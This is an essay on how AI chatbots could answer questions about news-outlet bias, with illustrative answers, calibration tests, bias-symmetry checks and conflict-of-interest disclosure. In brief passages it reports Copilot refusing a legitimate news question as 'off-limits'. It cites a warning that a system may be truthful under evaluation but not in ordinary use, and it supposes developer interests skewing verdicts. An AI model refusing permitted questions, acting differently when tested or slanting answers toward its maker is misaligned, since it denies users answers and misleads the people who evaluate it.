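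Broadcasters have a stake in these standards. Yezza and colleagues list protecting media organisations' brands among their aims, and the journalists who judged the answers work for organisations whose articles the chatbots cite. The EBU has also asked governments to recognise public broadcasters as "anchors of trust" in AI rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

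One of the guide's rules tells chatbots to avoid editorialising that could undermine trust in an organisation they cite as a source. The guide's examples are reasonable. In one, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for calling Donald Trump's tariff calculations "simplistic", a word RTBF had not used. But a chatbot asked whether the BBC is biased may need to cite the BBC and criticise it in the same answer. Read literally, the rule would discourage even accurate criticism. Developers can adopt the rest of the guide and limit this rule to opinions that a chatbot wrongly attributes to an outlet.

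### The New York Times

If a user asks whether the New York Times is biased, a chatbot could answer:

> If you mean political lean, the New York Times' news reporting probably leans somewhat left of the American centre. Studies agree much more on the direction of the lean than on its size. In a study of articles from 2013, people who couldn't see the paper's name rated about 20% of its political news articles as leaning left, 10% as leaning right and 70% as neither. An older study, which counted the policy groups that Times reporters cited, found a larger lean, but other researchers dispute its method. None of this shows that the Times gets its facts wrong. On a disputed policy, I'd suggest reading it alongside an outlet that leans the other way.

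The answer includes the 70% figure because it is the best evidence against a strong lean. "Probably" fits the direction because two very different methods both put the paper on the left, although an error in where researchers place the political centre could affect both. The answer includes dates so the user knows that the paper may have changed.

An answer based only on reputation would be shorter:

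> The New York Times is widely seen as left-leaning, although many people consider it a trusted source of news.

Both halves are true, but the user can't tell who holds these opinions or whether the paper's articles support them. The chatbot also hasn't said whether it agrees.

An evasive answer is worse:

> Media bias is a complex topic, and people have different opinions about the New York Times. It's a good idea to read several sources and decide for yourself.

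The same answer would be true of any other newspaper, so the user has learned nothing about the New York Times. Even the advice to read other outlets is of little use unless the user knows which way the Times leans, since a reader who follows it might add the Washington Post, which leans the same way in most studies.

Evans and colleagues point out that a system can avoid saying anything false by making no statements, so developers need to aim for usefulness as well as truthfulness. Yezza and colleagues count refusing to answer a legitimate news question as a failure. Copilot, for example, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that one of the country's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits".

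### The Wall Street Journal's news pages

The Journal needs a different kind of answer because the evidence about its news pages conflicts:

> The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages are conservative, but studies of its news pages conflict. A count of the policy groups its reporters cited in early 2002 put the news pages well to the left of the American centre. People who rated its online political articles from 2013 put the paper to the right of most large outlets. The studies measured different things, and the paper changed owners in between. I wouldn't call the news pages left-leaning or right-leaning on this evidence. To judge a particular article, you could look at which experts it quotes and whether it leaves out an obvious counterargument.

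This answer gives no verdict on the news pages, but it isn't evasive, because it is firm about the opinion pages and a user can look up both studies and decide which better fits their question. A user has reason to give the 2002 count more weight if they care about the experts a paper relies on, or to prefer the 2013 ratings if they care about how it treats the parties.

A chatbot should not average the two results and call the Journal centrist. If one thermometer reads 10 degrees and another reads 30, the temperature may be 20, but it's more likely that a thermometer is broken or that the two are in different places.

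### A little-known local site

Suppose a user asks about the Harlow Creek Courier, an invented local news site that no rater or researcher has examined:

> I don't have good evidence about whether the Harlow Creek Courier is biased. I found no ratings or studies of it, but that doesn't mean it's neutral. If you share about ten recent articles on local politics, I can look at who they quote and what they leave out. You could also compare its report of a council meeting with the official minutes.

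The second sentence guards against a mistake that Yezza and colleagues describe. Someone asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A chatbot that finds no complaints about a local site could just as wrongly conclude that the site is fair.

The chatbot could add a weak guess. Local papers tend to share their readers' politics, so a paper in a conservative county is somewhat more likely to lean right. If the chatbot mentions this, it should say that the guess is based on the county's politics and not on anything it knows about the paper.

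If someone insisted on a probability that the Courier leans left, the chatbot might say 50%, and it might say the same about the Journal's news pages, but it would be less confident in its estimate for the Courier. Evans and colleagues distinguish between a confident estimate of a probability, which new evidence is unlikely to change much, and an unconfident one, which encourages people to look further. Ten articles from the Courier could change the chatbot's estimate a lot, while ten more from the Journal would add little to the hundreds that researchers have already examined.

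### A state-controlled newspaper

For some outlets a chatbot should give a firm verdict. The People's Daily in China is a clear case:

> Yes. The People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, and it presents the party's position. You can expect it to favour the party on any subject the party cares about. It may still be accurate about routine facts, such as who attended a meeting. It is useful for finding out what the party wants people to think, but evidence from outside the party's control is a better guide to whether a policy is working.

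The baseline for judging the People's Daily is independence from the people it reports on. Few users would reject that baseline, and the Chinese Communist Party doesn't hide its control of the paper. It would be false balance for an AI to answer that "some critics consider the People's Daily biased."

State funding alone would not justify this verdict, since the BBC also gets public funding. A chatbot should check who appoints and dismisses the editors, whether the outlet criticises the country's leaders, and what happens to journalists who criticise them. It should apply the same tests to every government, including the user's own. For less obvious cases, it could cite the State Media Monitor, which has a published methodology and is run by the Media and Journalism Research Center, publisher of *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026).

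A state source can be right about a fact and still mislead by leaving out context. When RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy. RTBF's evaluator objected that the answer lacked crucial context, namely that two constitutional changes had helped Putin stay in office.

### Using a source you don't fully trust

Knowing that an outlet is slanted doesn't tell a reader which of its reports to believe. Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* gives the example of a liberal in an airport who sees Fox News report that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander, a liberal who distrusts Fox, would believe the report, as well as Fox's footage of a police press conference about the suspect. Even Fox's harshest critics don't accuse it of inventing events like these, and if it did, the scandal might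 shut it down.

Alexander then gives the reverse example, a Washington Post article that presented Abraham Lincoln as a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. Most of its statements were literally true, but it left out important context. For example, it mentioned that Marx had sent letters to Lincoln, but not that presidents get thousands of letters or that there is no evidence Lincoln read the ones from Marx. A conservative could reasonably distrust the Post after reading this article and still believe its report that the 2020 election was fair, because every major institution examined the election, while few people checked the article about Marx.

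A chatbot can give more useful advice about the New York Times or Fox News than "trust it" or "don't trust it". Readers can usually trust a slanted outlet on concrete events that many people witnessed and where rivals would quickly dispute a false report. They should be more careful with its choice of stories, its adjectives and the connections it hints at without stating.

The same skill helps with state media, though it takes more knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know the code can mistake bad news for good. Alexander says that when the Soviet government announced a "good" harvest instead of a "glorious" one, people understood that they would starve.

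*On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to Alexander, accepts his main idea but considers the skill difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern can stop working once people rely on it. If readers learned to believe every concrete claim and doubt every adjective, a dishonest publisher could put its falsehoods in the concrete claims. A chatbot should therefore base its advice on the outlet's recent record, with examples, rather than on a permanent rule about what the outlet would never do.

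### Testing calibration without an agreed truth

People will never fully agree on how biased the New York Times is, but a chatbot can turn its verdict into a prediction that they can check. It could give the probability that a panel with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives will rate next month's political news articles from the Times as left of centre on average. A tester would draw 200 of these articles at random and remove the names of the paper and its reporters before the panel rates them. The chatbot has to state its probability before the articles appear, so that it can't have memorised the ratings.

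The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. It is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This table is an illustration, not the result of a real test:

| Forecast | Score if it comes true | Score if it fails | Average if such forecasts come true 80% of the time | Average if they come true 60% of the time |
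|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

A chatbot that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. One that always gives 0.8 does better than this only if it is right more than 65% of the time. If two chatbots are both right 80% of the time, one that always gives 0.99 does worse than one that always gives 0.8, because the penalty for each confident mistake is so large.

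In general, if a prediction has a true chance *p* of coming true, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A chatbot therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it has grounds for, and a worse one if it exaggerates or hedges.

The Brier score also reflects how well a chatbot tells outlets apart, which a test of calibration alone would miss. Suppose half of 100 outlets lean left. A chatbot that says "50%" about each of them is perfectly calibrated, but it has told users nothing about any particular outlet, and it scores 0.25. Another chatbot says "80%" about 50 outlets, of which 40 lean left, and "20%" about the other 50, of which 10 do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.16.

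A test of calibration needs more than one newspaper. Even with 100 independent verdicts at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated chatbot could easily get from 72 to 88 right. The test questions should also resemble the ones real users ask, and many of those about the media are angry or leading. Evans and colleagues warn that a system might be truthful during an evaluation and less so in ordinary use.

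The panel supplies the baseline, so the test measures whether the chatbot can predict what a balanced group of Americans will think of the articles. A user who cares about accuracy needs a different prediction, such as how many of 100 randomly chosen factual claims will fail a check against original documents. For the People's Daily, the chatbot could predict that none of the next 200 articles mentioning Xi Jinping will criticise him, and it should give that a probability close to 1.

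### The symmetry check

A chatbot could be well calibrated overall and still be unfair. Suppose it gives 100 verdicts that outlets lean left and 100 that outlets lean right, all with 80% confidence. If 90 of the first group and 70 of the second are correct, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its stated confidence. But it was underconfident when it called outlets left-leaning and overconfident when it called them right-leaning. A tester should therefore score the two groups separately.

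A user can do a simpler check by asking the same question about an outlet with opposite politics and comparing the standard of proof. After the answer about the New York Times, the user might ask about Fox News:

> Fox News' television programmes lean clearly to the right. In a study of transcripts from 2013 to 2025, a language model gave Fox typical monthly scores of 68 to 81 on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Fox's website was more mixed. In a study of articles from 2013, people who couldn't see the outlet's name found its political news close to neutral and its opinion articles clearly favourable to Republicans. Fox's leaning doesn't mean its reports of events are false. On a disputed policy, it helps to also read or watch an outlet that leans the other way.

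The chatbot's verdict on Fox is firmer than its verdict on the Times because the evidence about Fox's television programmes is newer and shows a larger lean. Both answers are fair because the chatbot cites studies, separates kinds of content and doesn't treat slant as inaccuracy. They would be unfair if the chatbot cited research against one outlet and only reputation against the other, or if it excused the Times' opinion pages while counting Fox's opinion programmes against the whole network.

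Developers use paired political prompts to test whether a chatbot responds with equal depth and willingness, while this check tests whether it treats evidence equally. Using invented newspapers would make the check stricter, as it would for a test of credibility ratings. For example, one newspaper could have a blind rating of −0.05 (slightly favourable to Democrats) and the other +0.05, with everything else the same. A fair chatbot should be as confident that the second leans right as that the first leans left.

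The answer also shouldn't depend on who is asking. Yezza and colleagues report that when a Canadian broadcaster asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, its answer was that he was targeting mainly Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster was that the trade war was aimed mainly at the European Union. These were different chatbots, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testers could check for this by having one user ask "Is Fox News biased?" and another ask "Why is Fox News so biased?", then comparing the verdicts.

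Users can also test an answer with follow-up questions. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot whether you would significantly change your mind if you researched the topic yourself for a day. After the chatbot gives a verdict on a newspaper, a user could ask what evidence would have led it to the opposite verdict. If it can't name any, it probably didn't base the verdict on evidence.

### Who should set the standard

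Evans and colleagues propose treating an AI's statement as a violation if it is a "negligent falsehood", meaning that it is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise this. "The New York Times invents most of its stories" would be a violation, but "The Times probably leans left" would not, even if later research proved it wrong.

They describe two kinds of institution that could enforce the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements after a complaint. Either could belong to the industry or to the state, and either could fall under political control. For example, a government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings would become precedents that outlast the government.

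The danger is greater for verdicts on the press than for most other statements. Politicians want favourable coverage, news organisations want good ratings, and AI companies do business with many of the outlets, so none of them should have the final say. Evans and colleagues suggest using several separate bodies or a decentralised system like Wikipedia, and making it easy to revise past judgments. They say one group would find it harder to control several bodies completely, but admit it would be more likely to capture at least one.

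Blind panels would reduce the need for a central judge, because a university, a newspaper or a critic could run a panel and publish the results. Someone would still have to choose the panel, but others could repeat the test with a different one. An official body could then check only whether chatbots state their confidence, baseline and sources, without judging their verdicts. Evans and colleagues similarly want rules that prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to agree.

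Accurate verdicts may be unpopular even when they meet good standards. Evans and colleagues mention that Fox News lost the trust of some Trump supporters when it correctly called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. A chatbot that accurately tells people their favourite outlet is slanted may also lose some of their trust.

### When the chatbot's maker has a stake

The New York Times, one of the newspapers people most often accuse of bias, sued Microsoft and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal judge will soon consider whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. The US government has taken OpenAI's side, according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (ABC News, 2026). *Seattle Times and Newsday join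 publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than a dozen publishers' cases are now under way or settled.

OpenAI also has deals with publishers. *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced that OpenAI has permission to display articles from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and other News Corp papers in its answers. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want the Journal to look reliable, while it is in a legal dispute with the New York Times. If these interests affected ChatGPT's verdicts, the result could look like political bias in favour of conservative newspapers.

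That is a reason to check, not evidence that it happens. A researcher could compare a chatbot's ratings of an outlet before and after the outlet's relationship with the chatbot's developer changes. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Suppose ChatGPT's average rating of Folha's reliability rose from 0.70 before the deal to 0.80 after it, while a rival company's chatbot went from 0.70 to 0.72. The rival's rise of 0.02 might reflect a real improvement in the newspaper, which would leave 0.08 to explain. One newspaper would prove little, but there are many more deals to study. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) describes one analyst's list.

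Until someone does such tests, a chatbot should disclose the conflict. In ChatGPT's answer about the Times, one sentence would be enough: "The New York Times is suing OpenAI, which makes this chatbot, over the use of its articles." An answer about the Journal should mention the licence. The chatbot should disclose these facts whether its verdict is favourable or not, because a company could also praise an opponent to appear fair.

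Disclosure should cover lawsuits, licences and ownership. Every AI company also has some interest in how people see the press, because publishers argue that AI products compete with their work, but users would soon ignore a warning about this in every answer. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, is a borderline example because it has not sued OpenAI in this case but has joined a brief supporting those who did. A chatbot might as well mention the brief when someone asks about ProPublica, since doing so takes only one sentence.

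Developers can't rely on a model's training for current information about these relationships. A model trained before June 2026 might still say that Folha is suing OpenAI. Developers should keep an up-to-date list and give it to the model with the question.

Users learn from a disclosure that the company has a motive, but not whether the motive changed the answer. Some people will ignore the disclosure, and others will dismiss an accurate verdict because of it. The chatbot protects users better if it also names studies its maker didn't carry out or pay for, so users can check the verdict without trusting the company.
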